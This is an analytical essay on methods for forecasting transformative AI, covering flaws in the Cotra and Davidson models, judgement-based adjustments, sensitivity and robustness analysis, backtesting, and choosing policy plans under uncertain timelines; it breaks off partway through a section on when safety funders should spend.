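Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper about image recognition. It found that matching AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. Cotra lowered the figure, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for transformative AI. Without that adjustment, the wait in the table would have been 18 years instead of 22. Astral Codex Ten explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2020 matching AlexNet was easy. Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress had received the least thought of any component.

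The model's structure made the mistake worse, however. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in the retrospective, pointed out that Cotra used single values for algorithmic progress and chip prices where a range would have been better. As a result, the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

Putting algorithmic progress inside the model did little to fix this. In Davidson's model, software improves faster when research spending rises, but he started from the same slow rate as Cotra. After investors wake up to AI's potential, human effort alone doubles software efficiency every 2.2 years, compared with every 2.5 years before. At the rate in the retrospective, efficiency doubles in under eight months.

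Eliezer Yudkowsky objected more fundamentally to Cotra's method. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected somebody to discover a new way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such discovery has happened. The nearest candidate is the reasoning models of 2024. Cotra's model left out the gains from longer thinking, but Davidson's included them before they became important, and this moved the best-guess date about five years earlier.

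The retrospective also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when rerun with Epoch AI's growth figures. That rerun also assumed that AI could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research, which implied a much lower requirement for full automation. Faster growth alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The AI Futures Project similarly says that updating the model with newer data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model's structure stayed the same, so the error was in the inputs.

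The AI Futures Project says that a new model structure changed its forecasters' views more than new evidence did. When it replaced the *AI 2027* timelines model in December 2025, its median forecast for the full automation of coding became three to five years later. The forecasters attribute most of this change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before full automation. Inputs also played a part. In a later comment, the AI Futures Project conceded that *AI 2027* had overestimated how much AI was helping developers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its study of the question.

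Knowing that these forecasts left factors out was not enough to correct them. Kannegieter's review of Davidson's report gave five arguments for a later date, but the new data then moved the model's date earlier. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method as a way to set limits on the date. A model can set a firm limit if everything it omits would shift the date in the same direction. Here the omitted factors would shift it in opposite directions, because shortages of training data would delay transformative AI and AI's help with research would bring it sooner.

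None of the predicted dates has arrived yet. People who call Cotra's date an error mean that it disagrees with measured growth rates and current forecasts, which may also be wrong.

### Correcting a model by judgement

A forecaster who suspects that an omitted factor matters can adjust the model's output without rebuilding the model. In the December 2025 post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved the median arrival date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for the chance of unnoticed mistakes and limitations in the model. Lifland also guessed that a shortage of training data would delay progress a little, whereas the model implicitly assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. The 90th percentile of the forecast moved from 2062 to 2085.

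Lifland adjusted in the other direction for the period after the automated coder. The chance of superintelligence within three years of that point rose from 43 to 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy. The chance within one year rose only from 26 to 30 per cent, because factories take time to build.

The model clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition about where AI was heading. Kokotajlo thought the intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model, but still gave some weight to a feeling that the automated coder could not be more than five years away. Kokotajlo supported that feeling by citing the progress of the previous five years and *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions that came almost entirely from intuition and turned out fairly well.

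Adjustments can change the range a lot without changing the median. Davidson estimated how many years AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of mental work to being able to do all of it.

| Percentile | Model's output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The model assumes that AI improves smoothly, so Davidson added about ten percentage points to the chance that the transition takes less than a year. It also leaves out many practical delays, so Davidson made the transition longer in general. The two corrections nearly cancel at the median, so comparing only the medians would miss the effect of the omitted factors. But the 90th percentile is now 67 times the 10th, up from 16 times.

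### Honest accounting or an idle model?

One could object that a forecaster who may adjust the output freely doesn't need a model. If Lifland had believed in 2032 all along, the model could have given 2028 or 2036 and Lifland could still have found reasons to settle on 2032. The model would then have no effect on the forecast, and it might mislead readers by making an intuition look like a calculation.

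The forecasters' own views seem to have moved with the models' outputs. The earlier timelines model's output for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030. The new model's output was late 2030, while Lifland's view was mid-2032. The milestones differ slightly, but his view moved about as far as the model's output did. Kokotajlo also moved to later dates because of the model, against his intuition.

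Lifland's adjustment to the 90th percentile, however, was 23 years, much larger than any change the model's builders reported from improving its structure. The estimated chance that the automated coder takes many decades therefore depends largely on Lifland's judgement. That may be unavoidable, because a model built around current methods of AI development contains little information about a future in which those methods stop working.

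Published adjustments have an advantage over hidden ones. Readers can see that Lifland added roughly a year and a half, and can subtract it if they disagree. Cotra's adjustment to algorithmic progress was also public, but it was inside an input, so readers who looked only at the final date would have missed it. If Cotra had reported the date with and without the adjustment, the weakest part of the forecast would have been easier to find.

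Judgement is also the only way to allow for mistakes that nobody has identified, but for a known factor, such as training data, modelling is better. Forecasters who keep adding time for data shortages should eventually include training data in the model as a factor, where they could check the size of the correction against evidence. They could also write down their adjustments before they see the model's output, which would make it harder to steer the result towards a familiar date.

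Sometimes a forecaster can change the path of a model's inputs instead of adjusting the forecast by hand. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that if progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the rapid advance to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down. Instead of guessing how many months to add, they used the AI Futures Model to estimate the effect, and got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

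### Forecasts with a condition attached

Forecasters can also deal with an omitted factor by stating that the forecast applies only if it doesn't intervene. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update predicts when AI would reach each milestone if progress were as fast as technically feasible. If governments or developers deliberately slow down and the automated coder arrives late, the delay neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. Davidson likewise excluded unusually large efforts to slow down, such as delaying an AI's release by more than six months out of caution, but allowed for ordinary testing and gradual release.

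This is the right kind of forecast for a government that is deciding whether to intervene, since it needs to know what would happen otherwise. A student choosing a career needs the overall chance, which is

chance = P(no slowdown) × chance without one + P(slowdown) × chance with one

Suppose the chance of an automated coder by 2030 is 50 per cent without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 40 per cent. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38 per cent. Someone who quotes the 50 per cent figure without saying that it assumes no slowdown overstates the chance by 12 percentage points.

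A forecast that assumes nobody will slow AI down is hard to check, because people are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast or a slow technical path. Without a slowdown, the automated coder has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 on the fast path and a 10 per cent chance on the slow path, so the correct forecast is 50 per cent. Suppose also that people would slow AI down in 60 per cent of fast cases and only 10 per cent of slow ones. Most of the cases without a slowdown are then on the slow path, and the automated coder arrives by 2030 in only 35 per cent of them. Someone who checked the forecast against only those cases would conclude that it was too high, even though it was correct.

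Forecasters can also use a vague condition to excuse almost any wrong forecast, because deliberate caution, a lawsuit over a data centre and a nervous investor all make progress slower than technically feasible. They could prevent this by stating in advance what counts as a slowdown and how much delay it would explain. By Davidson's six-month standard, OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 was far too short to excuse a forecast that turns out to be wrong by years.

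An advantage of exogenous inputs is that forecasters can correct them later. If a slowdown reduces spending on chips, a forecaster can replace the assumed spending with the real figures and check whether the model gives the right capabilities for that amount of computing power. Forecasters have already rerun Davidson's model with measured growth rates. They can't do this with a time-horizon trend plotted against calendar date, because it has no spending input.

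## Testing whether a simplification changes the answer

Modellers have four main ways to find out whether a simplification changed a forecast. They can vary the model's parameters, track how uncertain its output becomes as they add detail, compare it with models that simplify differently, or run it on past data. Each test can miss errors that another would catch.

### Varying the parameters

Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the uncertainty in a model's output comes from each parameter. The modeller gives every parameter a range of plausible values instead of a single one, then runs the model many times with random values from those ranges. For a parameter X,

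first-order index = variance of (expected output given X) / total variance of the output

To calculate the numerator, the modeller fixes X, averages the output over all the other parameters, repeats this for other values of X and calculates the variance of the averages. If the index is 0.8, learning the true value of X would remove 80 per cent of the output's variance on average.

If the output is the sum of two independent parameters with variances of 4 and 1, the total variance is 5 and the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If the output is instead the product of two independent parameters that both average zero, fixing one of them at any value still gives an average output of zero. Both first-order indices are therefore zero, although the two parameters together determine the output completely. All the variance comes from their interaction. To detect it, modellers use another measure:

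total-effect index = average variance left when only X is unknown / total variance

For the product, this index is 1 for both parameters. For the sum, it is 0.8 and 0.2 again, because there is no interaction.

Forecasts of AI could easily contain such interactions. Suppose developers can work around a shortage of either chips or training data, but a shortage of both would delay automation by eight years. Each shortage has an independent 20 per cent chance of occurring. A forecaster who starts from a best guess of no shortages and changes one assumption at a time will find no delay. The first-order indices are also low, at 0.17 each, but the total-effect indices are 0.83 each.

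The sensitivity test in Kwa's note for METR resembles a first-order analysis. For each value of one parameter, Kwa let the others vary and plotted the median date of 99 per cent automation. Such a plot can't show how much the date depends on combinations of parameters, yet Kwa found that a date after 2036 requires two parameters to be high at once. Total-effect indices would show how much such combinations matter across the whole range of dates.

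If a parameter's total-effect index is near zero, the modeller has good reason to simplify by fixing it at a single value, since this will hardly change the output. But this holds only for the output used to calculate the index. A parameter for research taste may have little effect on when AI automates coding and still have a large effect on what happens afterwards.

The calculation can require a lot of computing. With 1,000 samples, the method used in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) requires 18,000 runs for a model with 8 parameters and 68,000 for one with 33. The 68,000 runs take 19 hours of computing time if each run takes a second, and 186 years if each takes a day. Puy and colleagues suggest that people may believe very detailed models are accurate simply because nobody can test them properly.

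The indices also depend on the ranges that the modeller chose. In the sum above, a modeller who overconfidently gave the more uncertain parameter a variance of 1 instead of 4 would cut its index from 0.8 to 0.5. The standard formulas also require independent parameters. In Kwa's model, the returns to labour and to computing power are not independent, because Kwa calculates both from their total and labour's share of it. A modeller could solve this by calculating indices for the total and the share instead.

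If AI never reaches a milestone in some simulations, the average arrival date is infinite and the variance is undefined. Forecasters can avoid this by analysing the chance that AI reaches the milestone by a particular year.

Ordinary sensitivity analysis can't test a factor that the model leaves out, but modellers can add a switch between a simple version and a fuller one. Puy and colleagues did this with a model of how much water farmers need for irrigation. One step estimates how much water a standard crop loses to the air, and scientists have about 50 equations for it. Two of the most popular can give estimates that differ by a factor of two or more. They added a parameter that chose the equation at random in each run. The model's estimates of irrigation needs then varied much more than with either equation alone.

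A forecaster could add a switch between Kwa's formula for combining labour with computing power and the one in the AI Futures Model. If the switch had a total-effect index near zero, Kwa's simpler formula would be safe to use for that forecast. However, the forecaster would have to choose how often to use each formula, and could test only formulas that somebody has written down.

### Does more detail mean more uncertainty?

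Puy and colleagues also studied whether adding detail makes a model's estimates more uncertain. They described each model with two numbers, which they call its effective dimensions. One is the number of influential parameters, those with a total-effect index above 0.05. The other is how many parameters the analysis must allow to interact at a time to explain 99 per cent of the variance. In the earlier example, the sum of two parameters has effective dimensions of 2 and 1, and the product has 2 and 2.

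Puy and colleagues measured uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the mean. They first ran 1,024 simulations with random versions of a standard test function. Then they combined 13 basic curves into more than two million artificial models with different numbers of parameters and interactions. In general, the estimates became more uncertain as the effective dimensions rose. Interactions mattered most, since uncertainty grew as they were added even when the number of parameters stayed at 15. Adding parameters without the most complex interactions did not always increase uncertainty.

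A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a forecast is the product of several independent factors, each with a standard deviation of half its mean.

| Number of factors | Standard deviation divided by mean | Variance explained by factors acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 89% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 69% |
| 8 | 2.2 | 40% |

Models of AI research multiply many uncertain quantities, so the same thing can happen to them.

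Puy and colleagues found the pattern in working models too. One simulates radioactive material moving from a waste store through a protective buffer, into the surrounding rock and groundwater, and finally into drinking water. The number of influential parameters rises from one to two, five and six across these stages, and uncertainty grows most when the material leaves the buffer. They concluded that regulators should limit the radioactivity that leaves the buffer instead of the dose people eventually receive, which nobody can predict well. AI forecasters also link uncertain stages in a chain, from chips to effective compute to automation to economic effects, and could likewise check where their estimates stop being useful.

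Puy and colleagues also compared three models of the Covid-19 epidemic. The simplest, which left out vaccines, generally gave the least uncertain estimates. Adding vaccination made little difference, but adding several vaccination strategies made the later stages of the epidemic much harder to predict. Studying vaccination still requires a model that includes it, and they recommend the second model for that purpose because the extra detail in the third doesn't make the options clearer.

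These results concern how much a model's estimates vary, not how far they are from the truth. Puy and colleagues deliberately studied models for which nobody has suitable data to check the output. A wider range may reflect the uncertainty more accurately. Replacing a fixed number with an uncertain parameter usually widens the range, because the fixed number hid that uncertainty. The irrigation models with one equation gave narrower estimates only because they left out a real disagreement among scientists.

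Adding detail can even reduce uncertainty if the new parameters are easier to measure than the one they replace. Suppose a forecaster's direct guess at a developer's computing power has a standard error of 50 per cent. If the forecaster can find the number of chips and their average performance, each to within 10 per cent, multiplying them gives an estimate with an error of about 14 per cent.

Puy and colleagues' results justify measuring the uncertainty in a model of AI research before and after adding each parameter, but they don't justify a general rule against adding parameters. If the range of estimates becomes much wider, the modeller should find out whether the new parameter revealed uncertainty that was already there or replaced a good estimate with several bad ones.

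### When models agree

A modeller can also compare models that make different simplifying assumptions. Levins proposed this in 1966, and philosophers now call it robustness analysis. If several models share realistic core assumptions but simplify everything else differently, a result they all produce probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

Levins applied this to the claim that an uncertain environment favours species that can live in a wide range of conditions. One model had two habitats, and another had a continuous range of them. Both left out genetics and assumed that populations evolve towards the best possible outcome, so Levins added a model of a gene with two variants, which gave the same result.

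Levins also gave an example of misleading agreement. Two quite different equations both implied that faster-breeding species have smaller populations, and that a predator can reverse this. But in both equations, a high breeding rate also made an overcrowded population crash faster. The biologists who defined the breeding rate had not meant it to have that effect, and real animals may not behave that way.

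Orzack and Sober thought that this problem was general. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews the dispute. If at least one of the models is true, anything that all of them imply must also be true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false in some way, or don't know whether any is true, and then agreement doesn't prove the shared result. Rival models can't be logically independent either, because if one is true the others must be false. Their agreement may reflect only "something common among the frameworks".

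Levins replied in 1993 that Orzack and Sober had treated each model as either true or false, when most models are partly true. He divided a model into a core, which the modeller believes or wants to test, and other assumptions that vary from one model to the next. The more plausible alternatives for those other assumptions a result holds under, the more likely it is to follow from the core, but evidence for the core itself still has to come from observation.

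*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) develops this defence with an example about pesticides. In the simplest equations for predators and prey, the average number of predators is proportional to the growth rate of the prey, and the average number of prey is proportional to the death rate of the predators. If a pesticide cuts prey growth by 20 per cent and raises predator deaths by 40 per cent, there will on average be 20 per cent fewer predators and 40 per cent more prey. The equations also predict that both populations will rise and fall for ever, but that prediction fails when a limit on the number of prey is added. The pesticide result still holds with that limit, and it also holds with a limit on how much each predator can eat.

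Weisberg says the modeller should next find the structure that produces the shared result and turn it into a conditional claim about the world. In this case, if prey growth mostly controls the number of predators and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey, a pesticide that harms both will help the prey. Weisberg accepts that support for this claim comes from earlier evidence that such equations can describe real populations, not from agreement between the models. To apply the claim to a particular lake or field, ecologists still have to show that the condition holds there and that nothing else interferes.

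This is a good defence, but it gives agreement a smaller role than Levins's phrase suggests. Houkes and colleagues describe a similar view, in which agreement can show that a result doesn't depend on assumptions made for mathematical convenience, but assumptions about causes need their own evidence. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, also argues that agreement confirms a result only if something connects the models to empirical evidence.

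Disagreement between models can be more informative than agreement. Houkes and colleagues describe researchers who used a new kind of simulation to check earlier findings about how communication affects scientists' work. Their failure to reproduce the findings helped them identify the assumptions responsible. Changing the whole modelling technique is a harder test than changing a parameter or one equation, but modellers do it less often.

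### What the AI models share

The feedback loop from better AI to faster research is too weak to sustain itself under the central settings of three models of AI research: the original AI Futures Model, Kwa's simpler version, and the model that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to data. These models share many assumptions, as the table shows. The table also includes METR's time-horizon trend for comparison.

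| Assumption | AI Futures Model | Kwa | Cunningham and colleagues | METR's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones-type equation for research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| S-shaped automation curve | Yes, for coding | Yes, for all research | No | No |
| Future computing power set outside the model | Yes | Yes, with similar figures after 2030 | Yes, held constant | Not represented |
| Feedback through the wider economy | No | No | No | Not represented |
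| Separate term for training data | No | No | No | No |

The shared equation makes the agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that the loop is too weak, and thinks any one model would find it too weak 80 per cent of the time if it is and 40 per cent if it isn't. If the three models' errors were independent, their agreement would raise the probability to 89 per cent. If the shared equation meant that they always gave the same answer, they would count as one model, and the probability would rise only to 67 per cent. A forecaster who thinks the errors are equally likely to be independent or fully shared should arrive at 74 per cent.

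Models can also share an assumption without appearing to. In the AI Futures Project's three-parameter model, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. In Kwa's model, uplift minus 1 equals f / (1 − f), where f is the share of tasks that AI can do. This quantity also doubles at regular intervals as long as effective compute grows at a constant rate. The two models therefore use the same automation curve in different notation, so their similar dates are not separate evidence for that curve.

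How much a shared assumption matters depends on the question. Suppose Jones's equation is wrong about large increases in labour, and increases beyond tenfold add nothing to output. With α, the returns to labour, at 0.225, automating 99 per cent of tasks in Kwa's model would then raise research output 1.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold. The difference is equivalent to about ten months of growth in computing power, so this error alone would probably not change the date of automation much. If effective labour later rose a millionfold, however, output would still rise only 1.7-fold instead of 22-fold. The agreement between these models is therefore a better guide to when AI will automate research than to what will happen afterwards.

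Weisberg's approach similarly implies that the similar dates from the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model support only a claim conditional on continued fast progress and an S-shaped automation curve. But these two models have less prior evidence behind them than the pesticide claim, because economists developed and tested Jones's equation on research that grew far more slowly.

The best way to find out whether Jones's equation explains the agreement would be to replace it. Trammell's alternative, which limits the effect of a sudden increase in researchers, would be a good replacement. Comparing Kwa's model with *GATE*, which includes feedback through the wider economy, would test the effect of omitting that feedback, as long as both models used the same inputs wherever possible.

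### Testing models on past data

To backtest a model, a forecaster gives it only the information available at an earlier date and compares its predictions with what happened. This works only if enough of the process the model describes has already happened. As Kwa's note for METR points out, AI automated too little research before 2025 for such a test.

If AI could do 5 per cent of research tasks in some earlier year, automation would have raised research output by only about 1.2 per cent in Kwa's model, with α again at 0.225. Nobody could detect an effect that small, because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Data from before 2025 can only roughly test the rest of the progress equation, such as how quickly improvements get harder to find, because staff and computing power grew together.

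Waiting a year or two may not help much, since the effect is still only 17 per cent when AI can do half the tasks. Measuring automation directly would therefore be better, and Kwa suggests several ways besides randomised trials and staff surveys. Researchers can collect records of people working with AI agents, judge whether each attempt succeeded and estimate how long the task would have taken a person. They can also give older AI systems the tasks that people now use newer ones for. This would be cheap but would probably exaggerate the gain, because people choose tasks that suit the newer system.

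Repeated measurements of uplift would be especially useful, since they show how quickly automation rises with effective compute. In Kwa's model,

1/v = ln(growth in effective compute) / ln((later uplift − 1) / (earlier uplift − 1))

where a high value of 1/v means slow automation. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold in a year and uplift rises from 1.6 to 2.2. Then 1/v is 3.7. If the later uplift was really 2.5, 1/v is 2.8, and if it was 2.0, 1/v is 5. Kwa's whole range is 1.5 to 4.2, so the trials would have to be quite precise to narrow it. Kokotajlo's guess that the excess over 1 doubles every five months implies a value of about 1.5, at the fast end of that range.

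METR's investigation of Anthropic already allows a rough test of Kwa's model. If the company's pace has doubled and its own AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.8-fold. In Kwa's model, that would require effective labour to rise about 14-fold, or more than fivefold with the highest value of α in Kwa's range. Both figures exceed even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Either METR's estimate is too high, or AI helps research in some way that the model leaves out, perhaps by improving the choice of experiments. But the test does not rule the model out, because the low end of METR's range is a 1.3-fold increase in pace, which would need only a 2.6-fold rise in labour.

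A modeller could raise α until the model matched METR's estimate, but that match wouldn't be evidence for the model. Puy and colleagues compare repeated adjustments like this to the Texas sharpshooter, who shoots first and then draws the target around the bullet hole. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing predictions before the measurements are available, and they can predict more than the final date. In Kwa's simulations, computing power per human or AI coder falls well below today's level if automation comes by about 2030, but stays about the same if it comes around 2035. Developers could report that ratio every year, before anyone knows when automation will come.

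## Choosing the level of detail for a decision

Adding and testing detail in a model takes time and money. For someone making a decision, that effort is worthwhile only if it could change their choice, so the options they are choosing between are a good place to start.

### When a better forecast is worth nothing

Suppose a government must choose between two plans for advanced AI. The early plan relies on measures that are ready within a few years, such as emergency powers and existing safety techniques. It is worth 10 if advanced AI comes early and 2 if it comes late. The late plan trains researchers and builds new institutions. It is worth 3 if AI comes early and 8 if it comes late. If p is the probability that AI comes early, the expected values are

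early plan: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

late plan: 3p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 5p

The two are equal when p is 6/13, or about 0.46. The early plan is better above that break-even probability, and the late plan is better below it.

If one model puts p at 0.6 and another puts it at 0.8, the government should choose the early plan whichever model is right, so finding out which is right would not help it decide. More detail would help only if it might bring p below 0.46.

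Models that give p as 0.3 and 0.6 lead to different plans. If the government thinks each model is equally likely to be right, its p is 0.45, and it should choose the late plan, with an expected value of 5.75. If it could first learn which model was right, it would choose the late plan in one case (worth 6.5) and the early plan in the other (worth 6.8), for an average of 6.65. The difference of 0.9 is the value of that information, and the government should give up no more than that to settle the disagreement.

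Perfect information about the arrival date is worth more than knowing the right model, because even the right model would leave the date uncertain. When p is 0.5, the best plan has an expected value of 6. A government that knew the date in advance would get 10 half the time and 8 the other half, an average of 9. Perfect information is therefore worth 3, which is the most that any amount of modelling detail could be worth to this government.

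### A plan that works either way

Now add a hedge, a plan that is worth 6 whenever AI comes.

| Plan | Expected value at p = 0.3 | At p = 0.45 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plan | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Late plan | 6.5 | 5.75 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Hedge | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The hedge has the highest expected value when p is between 0.4 and 0.5. It also makes forecasts less valuable. Learning whether the 0.3 model or the 0.6 model is right is worth 0.9 without the hedge, but only 0.65 with it. A study that picked the right model only 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because it would move p to either 0.42 or 0.48, and the hedge is the best plan at both.

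Regret, in the last column, is how much less a plan achieves in a given future than the best plan for that future would have. The early plan has a regret of 6 if AI comes late, because it is worth 2 and the late plan would have been worth 8. The late plan has a regret of 7 if AI comes early. The hedge has a regret of 4 in one case and 2 in the other. A government that doesn't trust any estimate of p could choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which is the hedge.

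This rule has two weaknesses. If p is 0.8, the hedge's expected value is 2.4 lower than the early plan's. The rule's choice can also depend on an option that it rejects. Suppose we add a crash programme that is worth 13 if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late. Its largest regret is 8, so the rule rejects it. But the programme raises the best possible result for early AI from 10 to 13, which raises the hedge's largest regret to 7 while the early plan's stays at 6. The rule now favours the early plan, although neither plan has changed. Regret is therefore more useful for finding where a plan fails than for making the final choice.

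### Many simple models instead of one large one

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, built a method around that use. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that relying on predictions can be dangerous in a fast-changing world and that computers can help people decide well without predictions. Analysts start with a plan and simulate it in many plausible futures. They then look for the conditions its failures share, and use them to improve the plan or compare it with others.

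Lempert (2016) describes a study of water management that tested strategies in 24,000 futures, with different assumptions about climate, demand and the behaviour of later decision-makers. It scored each strategy on 26 measures, including water supply, energy and recreation. Many of the options were adaptive, meaning that managers would act, monitor conditions and respond in pre-planned ways. Like sensitivity analysis, the method depends on models that run quickly.

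*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) tells a story about American military chiefs who order a combat simulation that includes everything. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs. Nobody can test it properly or explain its results, and its owners eventually abandon it and start a successor. Bankes doesn't blame size alone, since very large simulations of wind tunnels and nuclear explosions have worked well. Scientists could check those against experiments, but nobody can repeat a world war to check a combat model.

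When nobody can check a model like this, extra detail makes it look more realistic without showing that it is right. Bankes therefore recommends exploratory modelling, in which each run shows what follows from a set of assumptions and is not treated as a prediction. Since no single model is known to be correct, analysts can build many small ones, each for a particular question. They then use the results to argue for one policy over another, and people should be able to judge that argument without trusting the computer.

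Bankes also proposes a rule for adding detail, called selective resolution. Analysts start with a crude model, find out which factors could change the answer, and break down only those. Suppose a crude model shows that p could range from 0.5 to 0.7 depending on chip supply, and from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on whether AI systems develop good research judgement. Only research judgement could take p below 0.46, so the government should pay for a better model of judgement and leave chip supply as a single growth rate. Before doing so, it should vary the two together, in case a chip shortage matters more when AI judgement is poor.

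A model known to be wrong can still settle a decision if the direction of its error is known. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) gives the example of JANUS, a combat simulation in which new weapons work exactly as advertised. The army can reject a weapon that performs badly even there, since real combat would be harder, but it learns very little if the weapon performs well. Similarly, if a model of AI research leaves out only things that would slow progress and still gives a p of 0.3, the government can safely choose the late plan over the early one. If that model gives 0.6, the true value could be on either side of the break-even.

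One proposal for bringing robust decision making into AI policy is software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios, combining geopolitical shocks with different responses by companies and governments, so that think tanks could see where their policies fail. Think tanks would also choose signposts in advance, which are events that trigger a prepared change of plan. Its proposer knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and worried that think tanks might lack the staff to use the software. Think tanks may also see the signposts too late, because developers and governments have reasons to keep the most important developments secret.

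The method reduces the need for probabilities, but somebody still has to judge which futures are plausible, because a plan that must survive every imaginable disaster will be expensive and perhaps useless. In a discussion of *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, its author agreed that choosing scenarios arbitrarily is a real problem and that extremely unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive. The author pointed to research on selecting scenarios, but thought that some judgement calls would remain. Giving every scenario the same weight doesn't solve the problem either, because, as *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* points out, that assumes they are all equally likely.

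### Acting on a flawed forecast

titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model ended with practical advice. titotal had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objected strongly to people basing life decisions on them. In physics, titotal's own field, people generally want a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before they act on its predictions, and this one seemed to have neither. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, expecting that precise dates would only make people overconfident. The advice was to make plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

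A writer who works on AI governance accepted much of the technical criticism but disputed the advice. The writer argued that people who stay in their jobs and change nothing are also relying on a forecast, though an unstated one, that AI won't disrupt their lives soon. The writer thought that most people were doing too little about AI, and that it was reasonable to save less or put off having children for a few years in order to be prepared.

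The same writer doubted that a good hedge exists in AI governance. What is politically possible within five years is very different from what is possible within several decades. Someone who expects advanced AI very soon might try to work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might first spend a long time building expertise. Trying to do both might mean doing neither well.

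Lifland defended publishing the model, which he thought was the "least bad" timelines model available. He thought publishing it let others see where the dates came from and build something better. A reader answered that a forecast can be the best available and still not be good enough to rely on.

These arguments are about different numbers in the government's decision. titotal's main complaint is about p. If the same data are compatible with superhuman coders arriving within a year and with them never arriving, nobody should treat p as known to be 0.6, and a hedge looks attractive.

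The governance writer is unsure how much the hedge is worth. At the break-even probability, the early and late plans both have an expected value of about 5.7. A hedge that is worth the same in both futures must be worth more than that to have the highest expected value at some probability. If the best available hedge is worth only 5, one of the other plans always has a higher expected value, though the hedge still has the smallest maximum regret. If it is worth less than 4, the early plan is better even by the regret rule.

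Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that many strategies help whether AI comes early or late, which is some reason to think that hedges exist. For instance, urgent safety work also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. But detailed plans based on existing techniques are most useful if AI comes soon, while building up AI safety research in China is more useful if there is time. Hedging is probably better for an organisation that can divide its staff between projects than for one person choosing a career.

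The two sides also fear different mistakes. titotal worries about people who act early and are wrong. If the early plan is worth −5 instead of 2 when AI comes late, perhaps because the public stops listening to warnings, the break-even probability rises from 0.46 to 0.65. The governance writer worries more about being unprepared. If the late plan is worth −10 instead of 3 when AI comes early, the break-even probability falls to 0.23. Two people who agree about p could therefore still choose different plans because they value these outcomes differently.

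The stakes also determine whether the dispute over the accelerating curve matters. Lifland's updated model gave superhuman coders a 25 to 40 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland added that someone who rejected the accelerating curve but kept the rest of the model would still get more than 10 per cent. If "early" means by the end of 2027, Lifland's whole range and a sceptic's 12 per cent are both below the original break-even of 0.46. Both therefore lead to the late plan, and a government choosing between the plans could ignore the dispute. With a break-even of 0.23, however, Lifland's range leads to the early plan and the sceptic's figure to the late plan.

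titotal seems right that the original model couldn't support a precise probability. But rejecting a forecast of 0.6 is no reason to carry on with the late plan, which also needs a low p to be the best choice. Lifland's defence is sound as far as it goes, because a flawed model can help people think. Hodges accepts this use too, but warns that once people draw advice about the world from such a model, they need some other argument to justify it. Hodges had never seen a policy model whose builders didn't hope to influence decisions.

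### When should funders spend their money?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a real decision faced by philanthropists who want AGI to go well. They can spend their money now or invest it and spend more later, but if they wait too long, AGI may arrive first.

In the model, a single funder controls all the money and spends it on two things. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers, and influence means control over how companies develop AGI. With their best guesses for the main parameters, the equations are

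yearly change in money = r × M − x_R − x_I

yearly change in research = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

yearly change in influence = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

M is money in millions of dollars, starting at 4,000. R and I are the stocks of research and influence, and x_R and x_I are yearly spending on each. The growth rate r starts at 20 per cent a year and falls towards 8.5 per cent. The number c falls over time because more groups compete to influence AI developers. Influence loses half its value in about three years if nobody adds to it.

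Research and influence combine into one number, preparedness (S), and an S-shaped curve turns it into a chance of success:

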